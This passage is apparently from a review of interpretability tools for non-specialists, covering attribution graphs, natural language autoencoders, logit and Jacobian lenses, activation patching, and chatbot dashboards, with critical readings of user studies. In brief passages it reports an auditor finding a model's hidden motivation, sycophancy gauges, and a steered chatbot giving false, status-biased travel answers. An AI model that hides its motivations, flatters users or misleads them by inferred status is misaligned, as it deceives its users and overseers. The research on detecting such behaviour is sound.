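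Visitors to Neuronpedia can open a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, or enter another prompt and get a graph within seconds. According to Lin, users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025. Understanding a graph takes much longer. When Anthropic introduced the method, it said people needed a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words.

Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even for short, simple prompts. That fraction varies between graphs because the errors and the pruning vary. The method also copies the attention weights instead of explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it. Lin and colleagues describe an extension by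 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds nodes for attention and estimates which features caused it. It works for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model.

An interface could at least show the size of these gaps. If error nodes supply a large part of the input to the final answer, a visitor should see a warning before reading the diagram, because a faint node at the edge of the screen is easy to overlook.

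### Activations put into sentences

Features and graphs both leave readers with fragments to interpret. Since 2026, natural language autoencoders have offered whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for making the squared difference between the original h and the reconstruction small:

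‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖².

The researchers measure success by the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoders reconstruct, from 0 for always guessing the average activation to 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require readable text, and some early attempts degenerated into gibberish. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, and its explanations kept the style of those summaries.

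In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this removed "rabbit" from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But it worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The explanation had captured something that influences the rhyme, but not the model's whole plan.

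Because anyone can read these explanations, their errors are more dangerous. The explanation for the couplet also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such fabrications, and further training did not make them less common. General themes were right more often than specific details. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean history might give the correct dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

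Readers can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming them with other methods. They did this when Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a calculation, although the tool it had used, which they had rigged, returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for numbers ending in 92.

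Critics question whether a good reconstruction is evidence that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if two colleagues always say "umbrella" when they mean Tuesday, they understand each other, but anyone else would be misled. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that the reconstruction score rates a whole explanation, while readers need to know which of its claims are true. Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer these criticisms. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so there was probably no private code that depended on exact wording. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones,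 but the difference was too unreliable to show whether any particular claim a visitor reads is true.

Newer versions address the false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its text, instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of invented claims and bad writing during training in three families of open models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims partly by using activations from several layers and tokens. They also found that training for too long can make the explanations less useful for some auditing tasks, even though all their measures improved at first.

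Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor given written explanations of a model's activations discovered the model's hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. The verbalizer, which writes these explanations, produces hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

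### What a non-specialist can do with these tools

Anyone with a web browser can now search for a feature, read its top examples, test it on new sentences, steer a model with it, make an attribution graph and read explanations in English, all without writing code. The tools work only with access to a model's activations, so the public versions cover open models. A journalist who wants to know why a commercial chatbot gave a particular answer can't look inside it this way, and a graph of Gemma-2-2B answering the same question is not evidence about the chatbot.

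Deciding what the display proves is harder. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an open model that ranks job applications uses the applicant's age. Searching for "age" might bring up a feature with a promising label. The auditor should test it on applications from the audit, including some that reveal age only through the year of a degree and others that mention the age of a company. If the feature responds only to the applicant's age, the auditor can turn it up and down and see whether the ranking changes. Any large enough change to the model's activations may disturb the ranking, so the auditor can compare the result with a change of the same size in a random direction.

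If steering has no effect, the model may still use age, because the autoencoder may have split age among several features. The simpler test is to change the ages and count the changes in rank. The feature page is most useful after that test has found an effect and the auditor wants to know what else might trigger it.

It is unclear how many non-specialists could do such a check unaided. The lay participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did as well as the experts, but they were comparing photographs and received the correct answer after every choice. Neuronpedia's pages do not give visitors this kind of feedback on their interpretations. A designer could add it by hiding the activations for a few new sentences, asking the visitor to predict which will activate the feature, and then showing the result.

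## Lessons in which the learner runs the model

Feature pages and attribution graphs make little sense to someone who doesn't know what a token or a layer is. Several groups have therefore built lessons that teach these basics with a working model. The learner types a sentence, changes a setting or an activation, and watches the prediction change. Researchers have tested some of these lessons on people with no background in machine learning, mostly by quizzing them on how language models work.

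### A small model in the browser

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that runs GPT-2 on the visitor's own computer. The browser downloads the model on the first visit, so visitors don't have to install anything. GPT-2 is old and small, but it has the same basic parts as newer language models. More than 490,000 people have used the page.

The visitor types the beginning of a sentence. The page splits it into tokens and draws them as coloured bands that flow from left to right through the model. The bands split where an attention head makes queries, keys and values, and merge afterwards. To keep the picture readable, the page shows one layer and one head at a time. Clicking on a part shows its arithmetic. For an attention head, this is the table of query–key products, then the scaled table, then the final attention weights. A text card guides beginners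 through these steps in order.

Visitors have the most control over the last step, in which the software picks the next token. The model gives each possible token i a score sᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

The visitor sets the temperature, T, with a slider. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. A low temperature therefore makes the model more predictable. The software then draws a token at random from a shortlist of either the k most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p (top-p). Each further click adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, which is how a language model writes a whole sentence.

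Cho and colleagues hoped to correct the common idea that temperature controls a model's creativity. But one participant in their study praised the sliders for showing "how much creativity I want it to have", so learners can still hold this idea after the lesson.

### Comparison with a blog post and a video

For the study, Cho and colleagues recruited 90 participants online, all of whom were interested in how AI generates text but said they did not understand it. Thirty used Transformer Explainer, and the others either read a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2 or watched a well-known video series, both cut to cover the same topics. After up to 45 minutes, everyone answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory, such as why a transformer has several attention heads.

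Users of Transformer Explainer answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, which was significantly more than the blog readers or the video viewers did (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the new tool. Two-sided tests, which can detect a difference in either direction, would have given p-values of about 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

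The exclusions are a bigger concern. Of the 128 people who started, Cho and colleagues removed 38 because they failed simple questions about their material, rushed the quiz or spent five minutes or less learning. These checks are sensible, but the questions about the material differed between the groups. For example, Transformer Explainer users had to give the range of the temperature slider. If the questions were harder for one group, or if bored people gave up on the blog more often than on the interactive page, the remaining groups may have differed in ability or patience. The study had no pre-test that could have shown this, so Cho and colleagues could only adjust for participants' ratings of their own mathematical skills and knowledge of AI.

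The results for individual questions give some reason to think that the interaction helped. The advantage over the blog was clearest on temperature and top-k (p = 0.011), which users could adjust with sliders. Users scored comparatively low on the block in each layer that processes tokens separately, the only topic without interactive elements. However, three instructors, two of them co-authors of the paper, chose the quiz topics, so the quiz may have favoured the topics that the page explains best.

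The video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer users did, but scored lower. One of them said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details". Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand more than they do. A developer who only asks visitors whether a lesson was clear would miss this.

### Explorables and their static copies

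Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, ran a larger study that did include a pre-test. They used four of Google's Explorables, on fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, and language models. For each topic, one group used the Explorable, another read the same explanation as a PDF, and a third had no lesson. The analysis covered 605 adults in the United States, about 50 in each group. In the pre-test and post-test, participants read about a realistic case, such as a company using AI to sort job applications, and picked the risks and sensible remedies from a list.

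Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three conditions. The drop was statistically significant for people who had used the Explorable or read the PDF (p = 0.01 for both), but not for people who had no lesson (p = 0.11). Yet the Explorable users' ratings of their own AI knowledge rose from 3.56 to 3.77 on a five-point scale.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to understand than the other topics because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. A simpler explanation is that the second test was harder than the first. Explorable users first read about a program that summarises scientific papers, and then about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a court document. The fairness cases also seem to have differed in difficulty. People who had no lesson on fairness improved from 39 to 75 per cent, while Explorable users improved from 47 to 77 per cent. People are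 unlikely to have learned that much without a lesson, so the second fairness case was probably much easier than the first.

Comparing the groups with each other largely avoids this problem, if they all answered the same questions. After adjusting for pre-test scores, PDF readers scored 1 percentage point lower than Explorable users (p = 0.64) and people without a lesson scored 4 points lower (p = 0.13), but neither difference was significant. The best result for the Explorables was on topics that participants had not studied. There, Explorable users did better than people without a lesson (p = 0.001), but not significantly better than PDF readers (p = 0.19). It is hard to see why a lesson would help more with other topics than with its own, so this finding needs to be replicated.

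The language-model lesson also had little to do with its test. It lets learners blank out a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. This shows well that the model picks likely words, but the test was about the dangers of using a chatbot in court. Learners had to work out for themselves that a likely-sounding court case might not exist.

How much people interacted with an Explorable was mostly unrelated to their progress. But on the language-model topic, people who interacted more raised their ratings of their own knowledge more (r = 0.45), even though the group's test scores had fallen.

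### Reading a prediction halfway through

Transformer Explainer shows what a model consists of, but not how a particular answer develops from layer to layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets beginners study this with two research methods, the logit lens and activation patching. Its examples use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is hundreds of times larger than GPT-2. Because the model would not fit in a browser, it runs on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for researchers.

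At the end of its calculation, a model compares the final activation with a list of numbers uₜ that it stores for each token t in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token's score. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation h from an earlier layer:

score(t) = uₜ · norm(h).

Here "norm" is a rescaling the model always does before this step. The highest-scoring token is the one the model would predict if the remaining layers changed nothing.

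PatchLens arranges the results in a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the highest-scoring token, and clicking it opens the top ten. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the top token in the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 is "France", and "Paris" is third. The last cell of the bottom row shows the model's answer, "Paris". The other rows also end in predictions, because a language model predicts the next token at every position, even where the prompt already supplies it.

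The model might not output or use a word that appears in the grid, because later layers may overwrite it. The model may also rely on information that never appears in the grid as a word.

### Why the choice of lens matters

The logit lens can miss information because it treats every layer as if it used the same directions as the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to correct for this. It measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer affects the final activations, and averages the result over many texts. The average is a table of slopes, J, and the score becomes

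score(t) = uₜ · norm(J h).

If J leaves the activation unchanged, the result is the same as with the logit lens. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose h is (3, 1), the list for "tower" is (1, 0) and the list for "Paris" is (0, 2). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives "tower" a score of 3 and "Paris" a score of 2, so the cell would contain "tower". If the later layers typically halve the first number and double the second, J turns the activation into (1.5, 2). This gives "tower" a score of 1.5 and "Paris" a score of 4, so the cell would contain "Paris".

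Neuronpedia offers the Jacobian lens in the browser, with ready-made versions for 36 models. In its example, a Qwen model answers a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing down any steps, and the lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word is not in the question. Visitors can also swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes, though they can easily make the swap too strong in smaller models.

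Lincroft and colleagues chose the logit lens for PatchLens because it works on any model without being fitted to it first, as other lenses must be. It also uses the model's own final step, which is easier to explain to a beginner. These are good reasons for a lesson, but the choice makes the readings less accurate. An auditor should record which lens produced a reading and be cautious if a second lens gives a different one. Both lenses can only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary, so an idea with no token may appear as a related word or not at all.

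### Moving an activation between prompts

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what an activation contains. It needs two prompts that differ as little as possible, and three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The software saves the activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, the software replaces the activation of "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum", with the saved activation of "Tower". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model now predicts "Paris".

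In PatchLens, the learner drags the "Tower" cell onto the Colosseum grid, and a new grid appears with the changed cells in colour. Because tokens only take information from earlier ones, the change can spread to later tokens and later layers but not backwards.

One successful patch shows that replacing the activation at this position and layer was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" for these two prompts. The "Tower" activation must therefore have contained information about the Eiffel Tower in a form that the later layers could use. An accurate probe would not have shown this. But the patch does not show that the information is only in this place, or that the same place would matter for the Kremlin and Moscow. To find out, researchers repeat the patch for every token and layer and for many pairs of prompts. The Colosseum prompt has ten tokens and the model has 80 layers, so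 testing every combination would take 800 patches for this pair alone.

The patch also does not show that the answer depended on the tokens the learner read in the cell, although Lincroft and colleagues write that the learner has established this. The patch replaces the entire activation, which consists of thousands of numbers, and the grid shows only the few tokens that match it best. The answer would also have changed if the useful information had been in a part of the activation that the logit lens cannot read. To test the word "Paris", a researcher would have to change the activation only along the direction for "Paris".

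A patch that fails is even harder to interpret. The information may be somewhere else, or an earlier layer may already have copied it from "um" to the last token of the prompt. The two prompts may also be badly chosen. A beginner can't distinguish these problems from a fault in the software, so PatchLens starts with guided exercises that use prompts its developers have already tested.

### What beginners struggled with

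Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students without a background in machine-learning research. The students ran ready-made code to apply the logit lens to a smaller Llama model. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the top prediction in the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This could be a trace of a gender stereotype, but a single prompt cannot show a general tendency, and the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

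Most of the students had little experience with heat maps, the usual way to display logit lens results. They were confused that the model makes a prediction at every token, and explaining this took up much of the session. Several wanted to change something in the model as well as look at it, which is why PatchLens includes patching. Some students, mainly those who had been the most confident, left less confident than they arrived. One wrote, "I am now more aware of how confused I am." Lincroft and colleagues see this as a healthy correction. That is plausible, since the same students made competent observations, but the workshop did not test their understanding.

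Ten other philosophy students then tried the first version of PatchLens. Nine of them completed a standard usability questionnaire and gave it an average score of 51.9 out of 100, below the benchmark of 68 for an acceptable tool. Two students lost confidence after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results. The developers have since fixed this problem, but it shows that a detail non-specialists are unlikely to suspect can easily change the results.

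### PatchLens compared with Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned each to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. The session took about an hour, including a 13-question multiple-choice quiz after the lesson. Like the study by Cho and colleagues, this one had no pre-test. The analysis included 61 people.

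| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental effort, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on the quiz than the Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The data are reasonably compatible with anything from a Transformer Explainer lead of 2.78 questions, more than a fifth of the quiz, to a PatchLens lead of about a third of a question. Larger leads either way are unlikely. Because the interval includes zero, the study doesn't show that Transformer Explainer teaches more. It doesn't show that the tools are equally good either, because the interval also includes a large lead for Transformer Explainer.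 To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. If they had chosen one question, the whole interval would have had to lie between −1 and 1.

The study was too small to give a clearer answer, because it could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 questions. Detecting a difference of 1.22 equally reliably would take about 200 people, since precision increases with the square root of the number of participants.

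The estimate also depends on details of the analysis. In one question, all the possible answers mention the model's weights, a term that the PatchLens lessons do not use. Without this question, the difference shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. Including the six people whom the researchers excluded gives a difference of 0.54, while adjusting for two initial differences between the groups leaves it at 1.28. Transformer Explainer was ahead in every version of the analysis, but never clearly.

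The quiz covered only topics that people could learn from either tool. This made the comparison fairer but left out what is special about PatchLens. No question tested whether a learner could say what a patch proves. One participant spent a long time dragging activations and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work".

The groups differed much more clearly in the prompts they wrote. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, compared with one in the other group. This is partly because Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, while PatchLens shows nothing until the learner runs a prompt, and its exercises encourage learners to try their own. Most of the new prompts reused a pattern from the exercises. One exercise has the model complete "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that it has no access to anything said outside the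 prompt. Three people wrote their own versions, about a pet, a mother's name and the colour purple. For designers, this suggests that beginners will experiment if they have a question whose details they can change.

PatchLens users also reported less mental effort (p = 0.009). In their comments, about a third mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Ten per cent of PatchLens users mentioned problems with technical terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 45 per cent of Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens moves the difficulty from the subject to the controls. However, the comments were short, and the two people who classified them often disagreed at first. Lower effort also doesn't necessarily help learning, especially in the group with the lower average score.

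Both groups rated their own understanding almost the same, with a difference of 0.16 points in favour of PatchLens (interval −0.33 to 0.65). Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score better. But 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, so the ratings are a poor guide to what each person still needed to learn.

### Summaries written by another model

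Instead of teaching people to read a display, an interface can explain the display to them. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a website that does this for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It has three pages:

- The first shows a heat map of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output.
- The second shows a three-dimensional PCA plot that places the user's prompt among groups of example prompts for different tasks, such as translating or naming capitals.
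- The third shows a circuit graph, similar to the attribution graphs on Neuronpedia.

On each page, a second model that can read images receives the picture and the most important numbers and writes a summary in plain English or German.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. The students liked the PCA plot best and gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for clarity, although PCA plots can place very different activations close together. The heat map received only 3 for ease of use, and many students found the amount of detail in the main circuit graph overwhelming.

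On average, students with little experience of language models got 95 per cent of the answers right, those with some experience 98 per cent, and experts 100 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA makes the analyses accessible whatever a person's experience. But the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, a problem known as a ceiling effect. With nine questions, a score of 95 per cent means that the average novice got less than half a question wrong, so the experts had almost no room to do better. The sample was also so small, at 18 people, that the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.2 to 0.7.

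The study can't show that the summaries helped, either, because nobody used the site without them. The students often asked the person running the session for explanations, which visitors at home could not do. Even the novices were studying computer science, so the results may not apply to non-specialists.

ELIA automatically checks each summary for mistakes by splitting it into separate claims. It compares claims about numbers with the data from the analysis. For vaguer claims, it prompts the model that wrote the summary to check whether they are plausible. In a test of all the pages, 628 of 667 claims (94 per cent) passed.

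A claim that passes the check usually agrees with the analysis, but the analysis may be wrong about the model. In the nursing example, the occlusion map left both mentions of the degree unshaded, although a full point of the score depended on it. A summary of that map might include the claim that the degree had no influence, and a checker that only compared the claim with the map would pass it.

Some claims pass without any support from the data. In one example, OLMo-2 had to name the capital of France, and the summary included the claim that high activations suggested "a strong confidence in the model's output". The checker marked this as verified because late layers generally combine information. The probability OLMo-2 gave to "Paris" would have been a much better measure of its confidence. Visitors who see "Verified" will probably think it refers to the model. A label such as "matches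 the chart" would be more accurate, and the vaguer claims should have no label.

Eidt and Feldhus tested the circuit graphs on the model itself. For a set of example prompts, they removed the features and connections that the analysis had identified as important. This changed the output much more than removing random ones did. This result is good evidence that the analysis finds parts that matter, but it doesn't show that the sentences about those parts are true.

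### Knowledge of models and judgement of a model

Most of the quiz questions in these studies have the same answer for every language model. In one question from Lincroft and colleagues, for instance, a model writes that it is 99 per cent sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The correct answer is that the model generated the "99%" the same way as the rest of the sentence, so it isn't a measurement. Zhao and colleagues used cases closer to an auditor's work, but participants could only read descriptions of the systems, not examine them. ELIA's users did examine a particular model, but they only had to understand what the displays showed.

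General knowledge can still protect an auditor from mistakes. Another of Lincroft and colleagues' questions is about a model that explains why it gave an answer. The explanation is newly generated text, not a record of what happened inside the model. An auditor who knows this won't accept a chatbot's explanation of how it ranked job applicants as proof that it ignored their age, but will still need another way to check.

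It is also unclear whether such knowledge changes how people use AI. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. In one, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. In the other, students judged a model's answers more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

The question in the PatchLens study that came closest to the auditor's problem was whether participants agreed with the statement "I can explain why a language model produced a particular response". After the session, agreement had risen for more people in the PatchLens group than in the other group, but the difference was too uncertain to favour either tool. Participants were not then asked to explain a response. A direct test could give learners two versions of a model that ranks job applications,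 one of which researchers have trained to mark down older applicants. Half the learners would use the interactive tool, half would see only the rankings, and all would have to work out which version was biased.

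## Gauges beside the chat window

A gauge beside a chat window shows people readings from a model's activations while they use it, so they don't have to set aside time to study the model, as they do with Transformer Explainer and PatchLens. Researchers at Harvard and MIT have built such gauges for chatbots and tried them on users. Harvard's TalkTuner displays what the model has inferred about the user, such as their age. MIT's gauges display traits of the chatbot itself, such as empathy or sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

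### Guesses about the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) added a panel to a chat with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The panel has bars for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each showing a category and a percentage. They start at "unknown" and change during the conversation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025), "Hi, how are you?" can move the age reading from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult.

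The readings come from probes, which are trained on conversations with users whose age, gender and other attributes are known. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900, each with an imaginary user who had specified attributes. GPT-4 then classified the users from the text. Its labels matched the intended ones in 88 per cent of conversations for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for status. It usually couldn't identify a user's education unless the text stated it.

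To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is". It records the activation x of the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers, and the probe for each category turns this into a percentage:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x · θ)),

where θ is the probe's list of weights. If x · θ is 2, the result is 88 per cent. Each category has its own probe, so the figures for male and female need not add up to 100. The team dropped a category for non-binary users because the imaginary conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

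The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations held back from training. But language models had written those conversations too, and the text may reflect stereotypes of how a woman or a poor person talks. The unfinished sentence is another weakness. It prompts the model to guess, so the gauge reads an activation that never occurs when the model simply answers the user. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the user's own message, just before the reply begins, and these were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time. The information is therefore present in the model's activations when it starts to answer, whether or not it affects the answer.

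### Changing the guess

Users can also correct the panel. Clicking an arrow next to "male", for example, pins that bar at 100 per cent, and the chatbot rewrites its answer. The software does this by steering, like the control on Neuronpedia's feature pages, but along a probe's direction. In their tests, Chen and colleagues pushed with a strength of 8 in ten of the middle layers for every token of the answer.

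To test the steering, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute with answers that might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite ends of the attribute, and GPT-4 had to tell which answer was which, so guessing would succeed half the time. GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions when the steering used the probes trained on the user's own message, but for only 80 to 93 per cent when it used the probes that read the attributes best. Emneby and colleagues also found, for birth years, that the best direction for reading was not the best for steering.

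TalkTuner reads the model's guess about the user along one direction and steers it along another. When a user pins a bar at 100 per cent, the bar shows that setting, not a new measurement. The test shows only that strong steering can change the model's answers, not how much the model relies on its guess about the user in an ordinary conversation.

Some of the changes were alarming. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

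### Nineteen people and a dashboard

Chen and colleagues tried TalkTuner on 19 people, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. The participants asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat for one task, had the bars as well for another, and had both the bars and the controls for the third. The researchers call the prototype a design probe, a working model used to gather people's reactions and ideas. They did not intend it to test whether dashboards improve decisions.

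After six turns, the panel was right about the participants' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). These figures compare the bars with the real person, but a faithful gauge should match the information the model uses, even when that information is wrong. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the panel wrongly showed him as female, which explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases but did not count how often the bars matched the chatbot's behaviour.

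Participants used the controls to find more than the researchers had expected. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the status bar to low, and got one for eight days. Three got more detailed answers after pinning their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also found the answers better with the male setting, said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Nearly half the participants noticed some form of bias.

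One pair of answers could differ for other reasons, so to check whether income affects the itinerary's length, an auditor would have to ask for the same trip a few hundred times with different incomes, without the dashboard, and count the days. The dashboard is useful here because it revealed a difference in holiday length, which the researchers had not thought to check.

Participants wanted to see the bars again (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00). Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about their privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses about them. A chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad advice, although the link is understandable for advice on clothes.

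### How a trait becomes a gauge

Viégas and Wattenberg, two of TalkTuner's developers, had earlier proposed that chatbots should display both a model of the user and a model of the system itself. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab took up the second idea in two studies. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, show people the likely traits of a chatbot before they talk to it. The same team's *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (2026) updates the display during the conversation. Both use small open models from Meta's Llama family. The later version produces a score for empathy as follows:

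1. Claude writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for compassion, for example, and the other for detachment. Claude also writes 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job.
2. The Llama model answers every question under every prompt, which gives 400 replies. A GPT model reads them and rejects those that do not express the intended trait.
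3. The software averages the activations over each reply, and then over all the replies on each side. The empathetic average minus the unempathetic one is a direction v, known as a persona vector.
4. When a user sends a message, the software takes the activation a of its last token, just before the model replies, and calculates s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖².

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0). Then a · v = 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and ‖v‖² = 2² + 0² = 4, so the score is 6 / 4 = 1.5. The activation extends 1.5 times as far along the direction as v does. The activation's second number has no effect because the two kinds of reply did not differ in it. The first study divides by ‖v‖ twice instead of by ‖v‖² once, which gives the same result.

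Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so the software rescales them. The researchers ran simulated conversations with prompts that pushed each trait to both extremes. The software divides positive scores by the highest score from these conversations and negative scores by the lowest. If the extremes for empathy were 2 and −0.5, a score of 1.5 would become 75 per cent empathetic and a score of −0.25 would become 50 per cent unempathetic. Raw scores equally far from zero can therefore become very different percentages.

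The results appear in a sunburst chart, a circle with two rings. The inner ring groups the traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). Each trait is a wedge in the outer ring, and a higher score extends the wedge further from the centre. Hovering over a wedge shows its percentage. The developers chose this shape so that people could recognise a chatbot's overall profile at a glance.

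The sign of the score determines whether the chart shows "empathetic" or "unempathetic", but the formula does not place zero halfway between the two. Suppose the average activation was (5, 1) for empathetic replies and (3, 1) for unempathetic ones, so the difference is (2, 0), the v in the example. The activation (3, 1) equals the unempathetic average, but it scores 1.5, so the chart would show it as empathetic. Subtracting the midpoint, (4, 1), first would give −0.5. Another possible source of error is that v comes from the tokens of replies, while the score comes from the last token before a reply, where activations may be higher or lower along v for unrelated reasons.

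### The first study: more trust, the same prompts

In the first study, 80 people wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting, they predicted how strongly it would show each of eight pairs of opposite traits. Then 42 saw the sunburst chart and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise their prompt.

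The average prediction differed significantly from the average score for 11 of 15 traits. The sixteenth trait, toxicity, never registered on the gauge. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias.

Part of the mismatch between participants' predictions and the scores has simpler explanations. The 15 traits come from only eight scales, so one gap can count twice. Someone who rates a chatbot as honest when its score is slightly on the sycophantic side has both overestimated honesty and underestimated sycophancy. In addition, the gauge's maximum came from prompts that Claude had written to express a trait as strongly as possible. Participants did not know this, and a person who gave their chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy may just have meant that it would be very kind.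 Participants' predictions rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

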